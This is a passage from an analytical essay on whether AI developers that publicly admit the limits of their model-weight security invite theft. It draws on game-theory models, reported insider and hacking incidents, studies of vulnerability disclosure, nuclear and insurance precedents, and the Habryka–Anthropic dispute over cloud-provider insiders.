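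Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, compare disclosing correct information, incorrect information and no information. Zhuang and colleagues extend this work to repeated encounters. In each period the defender chooses between lasting equipment and short-term measures such as patrols, then tells the truth about the choice, lies or says nothing. The attacker knows that there are two types of defender but not which one it faces. In some of the numerical examples, a defender does best by lying or staying silent, even though telling the truth would cost less, because it can then pass for a type that interests attackers less. But if the attacker can see last period's defences, this works for at most one period.

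These assumptions fit fairly well, because a developer has private information and the encounter repeats. How long a deception would last depends on how quickly a state finds out what the defences were. The strongest intelligence services may learn this within months, through agents or probes, while a weaker one may never learn it.

In an example from *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, by Guo, An and colleagues, the stronger defender benefits from hiding its strength. A police station guards three districts with either one patrol or two, each equally likely. A successful attack is worth 12 to the attacker in districts A and B and 2 in district C, and the police lose the same amount. With one patrol, the station covers A and B half the time each and expects to lose 6. With two patrols that the attacker knows about, it has to spread them across all three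 districts to deter attacks, and expects to lose 1.5. If it hides the second patrol, it can guard A and B all the time. The attacker can't tell how many patrols there are, so it still attacks A or B, and the station with two patrols loses nothing.

The weaker station loses 6 in both versions. In this example secrecy helps a defender hide strength, so it wouldn't help a developer that wants to hide weakness. It would help a developer at SL4 that let attackers think it was at SL3, although Guo and colleagues also show that hiding strength is not always best. If the police gained 8 from catching someone in district C, the stronger station would do better by disclosing its strength, because it could then steer the attacker there and expect to gain 0.5. They conclude that secrecy is better when one side's gain nearly equals the other's loss. That is roughly true of a theft between commercial rivals,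 but not of a theft that might end in a catastrophe for both countries.

None of these models shows whether publicity would lead the developer to build better defences. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, argue that revealing a known weakness can be a net benefit if the target would otherwise remain badly defended. In the decision rule, this would raise $p$ now and lower it later, which helps only if the repair comes soon enough.

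### Vague claims and bluffs

A developer that doesn't want to publish an admission could instead be vague or overstate its security. The argument that an admission invites attack holds only if one of these alternatives would have prevented the attack.

A vague claim has much the same effect as silence. It prevents some attacks by the poorly informed service, whose estimate stays at about 0.50 to 0.60. It also carries little risk if someone tests it, because a break-in would not clearly disprove a promise of only "strong protection."

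A bluff can achieve more, but only if attackers believe it. Suppose a developer at SL3 claims to be at SL4. If the poorly informed service fully believes this, its estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Compared with silence, the lie prevents only operations costing between 40 and 50 per cent of the value of the weights. A claim of SL5 would lower the estimate to 0.10, but anyone who has read RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach would want proof.

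*Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) analyses claims that nobody can check. Its defender can retaliate either strongly or weakly and can freely claim either. If attackers trusted such claims, every weak defender would claim to be strong, so attackers can't fully trust them. In some equilibria (stable outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), the claims convey nothing. In others, they are partly informative, and the attacker attacks less often than it would if they conveyed nothing. The model is about retaliation, but a developer has the same motive to exaggerate its protection, so a bluff about protection may also deter some attacks without being fully believed.

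Attackers can check a claim about protection more easily than one about retaliation, because they can probe the defences. A bluff therefore mostly deters services that can't probe cheaply. Suppose the poorly informed service thinks it equally likely that the claim of SL4 is true and that the developer is really at SL3. Its chance of success is then 0.60. If the operation costs 60 per cent of the value of the weights, the service expects to gain nothing and has no reason to attack. But suppose a small probe costing 2 per cent of the value would reveal the true level. Half the time the service would find SL3 and attack, with an expected gain of 20 per cent of the value, so the probe is worth 10 per cent and costs 2.

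Once a service sees through the bluff, the developer is worse off than if it had been vague. The service now puts its chance of success at 0.80, just as it would after an admission, and it will discount the company's next claim. If the developer later builds real SL4 defences and says so, the announcement may not deter an attack. A service that believes the bluff but wants the weights badly enough may send the larger operation that SL4 would require, which a developer at SL3 is less likely to survive.

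### Deterrence by threatened punishment

Strong defences deter theft by lowering $p$ or raising $C$. A government can also deter it by threatening to punish thieves, which raises $L$, and by improving the chance of catching them, which raises $q$. A developer's admission that it can't keep certain states out gives those states information about $p$, but not about $q$ or $L$.

Suppose an operation costs 30 per cent of the value of the weights, and being caught would cost the state as much as the weights are worth. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the expected cost is 40 per cent of the value, and both services attack with or without the admission. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected cost is 60 per cent, and the poorly informed service attacks only after the admission. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected cost is 90 per cent, and neither service attacks, even after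 the developer has admitted to SL3.

The threat of punishment therefore doesn't always make the admission safer. When an attacker would have gone ahead anyway, a moderate threat can make the decision close enough that the admission then settles it in favour of attacking. Bier finds a similar pattern for spending on defence. As the attacker's opportunity cost rises from a low level, defences become more valuable because they can now deter. Once that cost is high, attacks are so unlikely that further defences add little.

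A state caught stealing model weights may face sanctions or have its diplomats expelled, and it may also lose the method it used to break in. If the developer discovers how the thieves got in, the software vendor can repair the flaw, and the state loses a tool it may have been using against other targets. This can happen even if nobody proves who was responsible.

Retaliation requires proof, or something close to it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, sees only imperfect evidence of who struck, and wants to punish only the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more readily, which gives the others more reason to attack as well. An admission that tempted one intelligence service might therefore encourage its rivals. Welburn and colleagues report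 that, in the same model, improving detection and identification together strengthens deterrence, while improving only one of them may weaken it.

The effect of an admission depends on its wording. "We do not expect to stop leading states" leaves the chance of being caught, $q$, unchanged, and a developer could add that it keeps detailed records and will give them to the authorities after a theft. But Anthropic's reported statement that its monitoring did not cover all use of its sensitive clusters could lead a thief to think $q$ is lower than expected. A developer that relies on governments to punish thefts it can't prevent should be more reluctant to disclose gaps in its monitoring than to admit that it can't stop some attackers.

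### Smaller states and criminal groups

The greater danger might come from attackers who know less than the strongest services and have to think harder about the cost.

A smaller state with half the poorly informed service's chances of success would raise its estimate from 0.25 to 0.40, so the admission matters for operations that cost between 25 and 40 per cent of the value of the weights. Such a state may well face decisions in this range, because it has to buy or build tools that a leading service already owns. If the admission causes any additional attack, the attack seems more likely to come from such a state than from a leading service, and would probably fail.

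A small intelligence service could also misread the word "state". Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded government programmes that specifically targeted the company, but a service with OC3 resources may be no more capable than the criminals the standard was meant to stop. If it counts itself among the attackers that the developer can't stop, it will overestimate its chances. A developer can reduce that risk by describing the excluded operations by their size and methods, as RAND does, instead of by who runs them.

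The developer does expect to stop ordinary criminal groups, so the admission gives them no encouragement to attack. They also have less to gain than a state would. Without a data centre, a criminal group can't make much use of the model, so it would have to find a buyer or demand a ransom. Its members also risk prison unless their own government shelters them.

ASL-3 also excludes employees with access to the weights. That exclusion probably encourages criminals more than anything Anthropic has written about states, because a criminal group can offer a bribe as easily as an intelligence service can. A group that might never have considered attacking Anthropic's network could afford to approach one of its engineers. A bribed engineer would still face the other controls on access.

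## Evidence from published weaknesses in AI and other fields

Whether admitting a weakness attracts thieves is partly an empirical question. If it does, AI developers that published such admissions should have suffered more attacks afterwards, as should organisations in other fields that described their own weaknesses. There is little evidence on AI developers and more from other fields, but most of the latter concerns disclosures that differ from an admission in important ways.

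### Attacks on AI developers

Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. In the attacks that became public, the thieves took or sought things other than weights.

In the best documented case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files from the company's network to his own cloud account for almost a year, starting in May 2022. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card, but does not list model weights among them. Ding still worked at Google in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer, so nobody there seems to have stopped him for about 19 months.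 According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

The case is weaker evidence of state theft than it first looked. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) and later reports. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions remained, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of one day short of a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business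 network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If a year is typical, the threat of prison may not deter an insider offered a fortune.

In early 2023, a hacker stole secrets from OpenAI by getting into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Metz (2024) reported in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI or the public, who learned of the hack more than a year after it happened.

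In late 2023, a Russian state group stole email from Microsoft, which develops AI models and hosts other companies' models. The group guessed the password of an old test account and then read senior executives' messages, as Microsoft disclosed in *Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024). This was a targeted operation by a capable state, but the group got in through a weak password, which an SL2 company should have been able to rule out.

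On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). No court has convicted him. Senior officials spoke of foreign threats, but the charge isn't espionage, and The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) notes that the complaint does not detail what he might have wanted the recordings for. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI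 engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. A microphone couldn't have captured the weights, but it could have picked up research ideas or a conversation about who has access to the weights.

Foreign companies have also copied American models without breaking in. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation uses only a model's answers, so these campaigns are not evidence about weight security, but they show strong demand for the models' capabilities. A firm that gets most of what it wants this way also has less reason to steal the weights.

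On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI's and Anthropic's protection of their model weights at or just below RAND's level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not independently verify the report. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

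One would expect Anthropic to be roughly "just below" level 3, because ASL-3 leaves out some of the insiders that SL3 covers. Faisal also describes the exclusions in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, and that description matches the summary on ai.rud.is.

Anthropic's objection is awkward for anyone who thinks silence protects a developer. If outside assessors could arrive at a plausible rating, a foreign intelligence service with better sources could probably do so too. But the objection may be right, in which case the rating is a guess and an admission by the company would give the service more reliable information. Either way, the newspaper obtained the rating without any developer choosing to publish it.

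### Whether an admission came first

Most of these incidents can't have followed a company's admission that its security excludes state attackers. Ding began copying files and the hacker got into OpenAI's forum before Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. A group got into Microsoft's email two months after that, but it was first looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

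Only the recording device case fits the timing. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic reportedly wrote in a risk report that no frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders. According to the FBI's complaint, the OpenAI engineer used an AI agent to ask about meeting rooms and calendars for about a month up to 16 September, so the questions began around the time of Anthropic's report. No public evidence links the questions to the report, and an engineer who had worked at OpenAI for a year had better ways to learn how it guarded its conference rooms than a competitor's risk report.

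No theft became public after Anthropic's admissions, but this is only weak evidence that the admissions did no harm, because a successful spy leaves little to report. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk, Jeffrey, a former member of Anthropic's security team, said that most state attacks are never detected. He based this on leaked US National Security Agency records, which list targets that mostly do not match any publicly known breach. He expected that someone had already stolen weights, but this was an informed guess and he named no case.

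In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that used a software flaw before it was publicly known. They found 18 flaws that had been used this way, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as such. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. The study includes only attacks that eventually came to light, so the true average is probably longer.

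If most thefts stay secret, a year with no publicly known theft is weak evidence that admissions are harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that thieves take weights from leading developers three times a year on average if admissions have no effect, and six times if admissions double the rate. If the thefts are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance of a year with no publicly known theft is $e^{-0.3}$, or 74 per cent, at the lower rate and $e^{-0.6}$, or 55 per cent, at the higher one. Such a year is therefore only 1.35 times as likely if admissions have no effect as it is if they double the rate. If every theft became public, it would be about 20 times as likely.

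The record also depends on which companies choose to disclose break-ins. A company that is candid about the limits of its security may be more willing to report a break-in. If so, admissions of weakness would correlate with reported thefts even if they caused none. OpenAI's silence about the forum hack shows how much discretion companies have had over what to disclose.

Developers' logs of attempted break-ins would be much better evidence, because failed attempts must be far more common than thefts. A researcher could compare the number of attempts in the months before and after an admission, using developers that published nothing at that time as a comparison group. I still would not expect a clear answer, because there are few leading developers and their models keep getting more valuable, which attracts attackers regardless of what anyone publishes.

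### Studies of disclosure and later attacks

Researchers have better data on software flaws, because each flaw has a publication date and many computers record attacks on it. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used honeypots, which are decoy computers that log everything an intruder tries, to compare attacks on flaws that were still secret, flaws that were public but had no patch (a repair issued by the vendor), and flaws that had a patch.

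On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. After adjusting for the time since publication, the researchers found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks on it, but patching an unpublished flaw caused a temporary spike. The spike probably occurs because attackers can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, then attack users who haven't installed the patch.

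Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used alerts from companies' intrusion-detection systems to compare reporting a flaw to everyone at once (full disclosure) with reporting it first to those who could repair it. After full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the companies, but the total volume of attacks did not change. So full disclosure mainly made attacks happen earlier, when fewer defenders were ready. The effect was larger when many flaws became public together and security staff were stretched.

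*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012), an earlier paper by the same two researchers and Ramsey, studied companies that buy flaws from their finders and pass them to vendors. Over two years of alerts, flaws reported this way led to fewer attempted attacks, and the attacks spread more slowly. The finding supports telling the people who can act before telling the public, at least when a known person can make a specific repair.

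The largest effect is in the study by Bilge and Dumitras, where the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times after a flaw became public. But most of the later attackers were presumably using a method somebody else had found. The people who had secretly used the flaw for ten months gained nothing from its publication, and could no longer use it once defenders had patched it. A leading intelligence service interested in model weights is more like these earlier attackers than the later ones.

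Company risk disclosures are closer to an admission because they describe a general danger and rarely a method. US-listed companies describe their main risks in annual reports. *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (Wang, Kannan and Ulmer, 2013) tested whether the wording was related to later breaches in the news. A decision tree built on the text classified companies correctly about 77 per cent of the time. Companies that described their efforts to reduce the risk were less likely to have a breach reported later.

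An accuracy of 77 per cent is less useful to an attacker than it sounds. If 5 per cent of companies suffer a breach, and the model is right about 77 per cent of those companies and 77 per cent of the others, only about 15 per cent of the companies it flags will suffer one.

More importantly, the result doesn't show that attackers read the reports. Managers who know their company's security is weak may describe its risks differently, and criminals may break in because of that weakness. The same association would then appear even if no attacker had read an annual report. Wang and colleagues treat the wording as a sign of what the company knows internally, which fits this explanation at least as well as the idea that the wording attracted attackers.

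In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern. They scored each US listed company by how closely its risk disclosures resembled those of companies that hackers had recently hit. A high score predicted future attacks. Again, the score could reflect the kind of business a company runs, and it was higher in information technology. Neither study compares a company that disclosed a risk with an otherwise identical one that did not, which is the comparison needed to support the invitation argument.

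Both studies also measure only breaches that became public. This covers theft of customer records tolerably well, because most affected companies have to notify the customers. It is a poor measure of weight theft, since the victim may not know of the theft and may have nobody outside the company to notify.

### A published audit before a state theft

Starting in 2007, the inspector general of the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds files on federal employees, each year published general descriptions of serious weaknesses in the agency's information security. Jeffrey describes how Chinese state hackers then stole about 22 million records, including forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts.

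The dates complicate the idea that the inspector general's published warnings invited this attack. The hackers had already copied the clearance files by November 2014, when the best-known warning reported that the agency had not completed security authorisation for 11 of the 21 systems due for it that year. They may have read the audits published before the theft. But files on millions of people with access to secrets would have attracted a rival intelligence service anyway, and the attackers still had to find their own way in.

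The audits did not lead the agency to fix its systems in time either. An official overseer published criticism for seven years, which gave attackers whatever hints it contained but gave the public little protection. A developer's admission could have the same result if nobody can make the developer act on it.

### What carries over from flaws to limits

Publishing a software flaw gives attackers all or most of a working method, which they can use against every computer that runs the software. A developer that admits it can't defend against leading states gives them no such method, and the admission concerns only one company. The studies of published flaws therefore probably overstate how much such an admission would increase attacks.

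The benefits are smaller too. Once a flaw is public, every user can install the patch, but one developer's admission doesn't give its competitors a fix. The added risk could also last longer. Arora and colleagues found that attacks faded after a patch because the opportunity was closing, but a developer may need years to build SL4 or SL5 defences, and a small increase in risk could persist until then.

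Some admissions describe something between a flaw and a limit. Anthropic's reported statement that its monitoring missed some use of sensitive clusters is closer to describing a flaw, because an attacker could plan around the gap and the company could repair it. Mitra and Ransbotham's finding applies fairly directly to such a statement, and the developer should close the gap before disclosing it.

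### Nuclear plants and enemy states

The 1967 rule that US nuclear plants need not be designed to withstand enemy attack came out of a dispute over two reactors that a power company wanted to build at Turkey Point, south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who opposed the licence, argued that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had to consider an attack from Cuba. The Commission refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

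The Commission had argued that no practicable design could withstand the full range of modern weapons, and that stopping an enemy was the job of the armed forces and internal security agencies. It also thought that forecasts of which plant an enemy might attack, and how, would be extremely speculative. A hearing on the subject would have required sensitive information about the country's defences and diplomacy. The exclusion kept such secrets out of public hearings because licence applicants no longer had to discuss how well the country could protect a reactor from Cuba.

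Owners still have to defend against sabotage by a smaller force, which the NRC calls the design basis threat. Its public regulations describe this force in general terms as well-trained attackers with suitable weapons, possibly helped by an insider, who may use vehicles or attack computers. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret. The NRC stages mock attacks at each plant at least every three years and publishes overall results, but withholds details that would help a real attacker. This is close to disclosing the class of attacker while withholding the route of attack, with a regulator who knows both.

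The boundary can be hard to apply, because a small team of trained saboteurs could belong to a terrorist group or to a foreign government, and guards at the fence can't tell which. Since 2009 the NRC has also required designers of new reactors, despite the exclusion, to assess the effects of a large airliner hitting the plant, although it does not count such a crash as part of the design basis threat.

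No foreign state is publicly known to have attacked a US nuclear plant by force, probably because that would be an act of war against a nuclear-armed country. The lack of attacks is therefore weak evidence about the exclusion's effect. But in 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russian intelligence officers over a hacking campaign that had reached the business network of the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. The officers allegedly targeted more than 500 companies and other organisations, most of which had no such exclusion, so the rule is unlikely to have drawn them to Wolf Creek.

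AI developers lack the two things that make the nuclear exclusion tolerable. An enemy that bombs a reactor is easy to identify and can expect retaliation, while a spy who copies a file may be hard to identify and have little reason to fear retaliation. The armed forces had also accepted responsibility for defending the country long before it had reactors, but perhaps no government has accepted responsibility for defending a developer's weights.

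### Cyber insurance and state-backed attacks

Insurers exclude attackers for a different reason: one attack could produce more claims than they can pay. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded warlike acts. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not cover such an attack on a company uninvolved in the conflict, and the parties settled in January 2024.

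Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had by then ordered clearer wording. *State Backed Cyber-Attack Exclusions* (Lloyd's, 2022) required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude at least those state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The rule applied to policies starting or renewing from the end of March 2023. Insurers may still cover smaller state-backed attacks.

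The insured company normally bears the excluded loss, unless it can buy extra cover or its government helps cover it. In 2022, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that federal agencies assess whether a national scheme for catastrophic cyber losses was needed. The standard clauses are public, but companies usually keep their own policies private, partly because an extortionist who knows how much the insurer will pay can demand that amount.

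Nobody appears to have tested whether states attacked more after the new insurance exclusions took effect. There is little reason to expect an increase, since a state that wants to disrupt a company or copy its files doesn't care who pays for the damage. An insurance exclusion also doesn't show how strong the victim's defences are, so it is poor evidence about whether disclosing a security weakness invites attacks.

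Insurance offers evidence of the trouble with excluding attackers by identity. Lloyd's required each policy to set out how the insurer and the customer would agree on whether a state was behind an attack, because otherwise they would argue about it afterwards. AI developers could have the same argument with their overseers. If a claim excludes "state attackers" and the weights disappear, the developer has a reason to blame a state, and outsiders may have no evidence to contradict it. This matters because even a state attack can be simple, as in the Microsoft intrusion, which a state carried out by guessing a password. If a claim instead excluded operations above a certain size and skill, the developer would be answerable for that kind of failure, whoever the thief was.

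### Chips and physical attackers

Confidential computing chips are the example most relevant to model weights, because developers may rely on them to keep the weights encrypted in use. Intel and AMD sell processors that protect data even from the machine's administrators. Both companies say this protection does not cover some attackers with physical access to the hardware, such as those who can tamper with the connection between the processor and its memory.

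The data centre's operator has to guard against these attackers with locks, cameras and checks on staff, but customers buy confidential computing partly so that they don't have to trust the operator. The chips' cryptographic keys are secret, while the exclusion and much of the design are public.

In 2025 several academic teams used physical access to servers to undermine protections in current Intel and AMD products. Their projects, which included *Battering RAM*, *WireTap* and *TEE.fail*, used equipment that cost from about $50 to under $1,000. Intel and AMD had already said that their protections did not cover such attacks, and they responded that the attacks were outside the scope of what the products promised.

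Attackers targeted the excluded area more clearly in this field than in the other two. But they were academics who wanted to publish, which made an untested boundary attractive to them. A thief would keep the method private. The published exclusion probably helped the researchers choose a target, and customers then learned how cheaply somebody could exploit the excluded weakness.

The low price was the important finding, because it meant that a dishonest technician with a modest budget could have carried out the attack. A reader of "physical attackers are out of scope" might have imagined an intelligence service with a specialised laboratory, even though the wording remained accurate. An AI developer that excludes "sophisticated" attackers runs the same risk of misleading readers, who will assume that such attackers are rare until someone tests what the attack costs.

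The makers could not simply patch the problem, because stronger memory protection requires hardware changes and can slow the hardware down. Customers who need protection from physical attackers have to guard the building or wait for better chips. Gekker and colleagues likewise propose dedicated hardware to protect weights, partly because they consider the current kind of protected environment insufficient for highly sensitive national security work.

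## Why overseers may need the admission

An admission that raises the risk of theft only a little can still be worth publishing if people outside the company's management can act on it. Regulators, governments, investors, customers, researchers and employees would each use it for a different purpose.

### What each overseer would use it for

A regulator has to estimate the residual risk. Suppose criminal groups make ten serious attempts a year on a developer's weights, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and states make two, each with a 40 per cent chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10 per cent if only criminals are counted and 67 per cent if states are included. A regulator who hears only that the defences stop 99 per cent of the attacks the company plans for will estimate 10 per cent.

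A government deciding whether to help defend a company needs to know which attacks the company can't stop by itself. An official who thinks a developer can already withstand attacks by states has no reason to offer help. An intelligence agency can learn about the developer's weaknesses in private, but the legislators who would vote on funding do much of their work in public and need a public statement they can quote.

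The value of an investor's stake depends partly on nobody else having the company's models. Customers have a stake too, because someone with a copy of the weights can search it, without the developer noticing, for inputs that make the model misbehave, and then try those inputs on companies that use the original. A bank that lets a model handle payments might therefore want to know whether a foreign intelligence service could have a copy.

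Researchers who test a security claim need to know which attacker to imitate. Intel and AMD gave chip researchers a starting point by stating publicly that their security claims don't cover physical attackers.

An employee who wants to report a breach needs a written commitment to compare with what she has seen. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic let staff report suspected non-compliance anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. Suppose an engineer who works with the weights discovers that she could copy them alone. Before the amendment of 14 May 2025, she could have reported this as a failure to meet the ASL-3 standard. The amended standard no longer covered theft by people with her access. She could still report that the rule requiring several people's approval wasn't working, but only because Anthropic had announced that rule separately.

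The researcher and the employee mainly need to know which attackers the claim covers. The regulator and the government also need to know how the developer expects its security to fare against the attackers the claim excludes, which they can learn only from an admission, public or private.

### Claims that nobody can disprove

A developer that promises "strong security" can defend the promise after almost any failure. It can say that thieves who took the weights were exceptionally capable, or that hired testers who broke in had more skill or time than the attackers it had in mind.

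Naming the attacker makes a fair test possible. Suppose a developer claims to stop nine out of ten OC3 operations and hires a team with roughly the resources of an OC3 group to test its defenses. If the claim is true and the tests are independent, the team would succeed in all three of three tests only once in a thousand ($0.1^3$), so three successes would be strong evidence against the claim. A single success would not be, because the developer expected one operation in ten to succeed.

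A few tests can discredit a precise claim but can't establish it, even if the testers fail every time. Testers would fail three times in a row 73 per cent of the time if the defences stop nine operations in ten, and still 12.5 per cent of the time if they stop only half.

The admission is almost as hard to disprove as the vague promise. If a developer says it doesn't expect to stop leading states, it isn't proved wrong when no state tries, or when one tries and fails. Overseers can hold the developer to the rest of its security claim, so excluding states helps them only if the rest is substantial.

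### The dispute over cloud providers

The best example of an outsider using a written scope is a post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) used the wording of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to argue, in five steps, that the company had probably broken the policy.

1. Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers against which it must be "highly protected". It made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
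2. These companies host Claude in many ordinary data centres, judging by the regions where they offer it, so they hold copies of the weights.
3. If a senior executive approved, an espionage team at one of them could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs or sending a new copy to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
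5. Anthropic was therefore not highly protected against an attacker it had promised to stop.

The second and third steps are inferences from outside Anthropic. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs in its hosts' buildings, but he couldn't check. For the fourth step, he cited an Anthropic report on what it would take to keep a model's data secret from the machine's owner. He wrote that most of those measures were not standard practice in data centres. The cheap physical attacks on Intel and AMD processors make the fourth step more plausible in general, though they don't show that anyone could copy Claude.

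Habryka also considered whether Anthropic's exclusions might apply. One covered the roughly ten non-state groups capable of novel zero-day attacks. An espionage team that owns the building doesn't need such an attack, and if Amazon and Google counted, he doubted that there could be only about ten such groups. The policy also excluded "sophisticated insiders", but he and everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

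He estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He did not call the arrangement reckless, and was mainly concerned with whether the policy meant anything.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka took this to mean that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's approval, and asked whether that was right. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. The two replies are compatible, because a company can apply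 a standard everywhere that excludes the attacker in question. But someone who read only the first reply could easily have taken it as a denial.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote more explicitly that the attack was out of scope and that the amendment made this clear. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He also cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support his broader reading of "insider". At the current level of capability, he worried mostly about individual terrorists and small groups, so he thought stopping opportunistic thieves was enough. He acknowledged that his reading might be unusual and promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

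Habryka answered that this reading would exclude about 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Oddly, the reading would also mean that Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive, and a theft by that executive would not count against the policy.

Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who fell under the definition of a sophisticated insider. He had understood the term to mean someone with *authorised* access to the *weights*, but the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and he wasn't sure why.

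This answer weakened Anthropic's defence. If "sophisticated insider" covers anyone who can reach the machines, the policy excludes a great many people, including technicians in Google data centres. If it covers only people with authorised access, those technicians are in scope and Anthropic must be highly protected against them. Karnofsky later commented that he counted partner employees with physical but not authorised access as in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, although he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls. Habryka still thought such protection unlikely, and the exchange ended there.

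### What the wording made possible

Because of the list of attackers, Habryka and Anthropic needed only a few comments to get from a general accusation to the narrow factual question of whether an unauthorised person at a cloud company could copy the weights. Without the list, Habryka could have written only that Anthropic's security seemed weak, and Anthropic could have replied that it was strong.

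Readers could not answer that question from the wording. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, so an auditor could presumably have asked for that documentation. But Habryka had only the word of two employees, one of whom had called his view an impression. Nobody had the authority to rule on what "insider" meant. Habryka offered to bet on how a neutral third party would read it, and was about 75 per cent confident of winning.

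The dispute also left open a problem unrelated to cloud companies. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If a gang steals the login of an engineer with access to the weights, the gang is in scope on Anthropic's list, but the engineer is not. The sensible reading is that Anthropic must stop the gang, but a defence that assumes engineers are honest may not stop someone using a stolen login.

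Habryka suggested three remedies: an explicit exception for the major cloud providers, a different word for the excluded group, or at least a definition of "insider". Anthropic later removed the list of attackers from its policy. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused this, but Karnofsky had written in the same discussion that so much specific detail was probably a bad idea. According to the summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic still excluded "sophisticated insiders" in August 2026, even though it had removed the list that partly defined the term.

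The episode gives other developers an uncomfortable incentive to keep their policies vague. Anthropic was accused because it had published enough detail for someone to check, while a developer with a vaguer policy and the same cloud contracts faced no comparable accusation.

### How the frameworks score on security

Vague policies are common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared twelve published safety frameworks. It scored each one on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0 per cent if the company didn't mention the matter to 100 per cent. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will".

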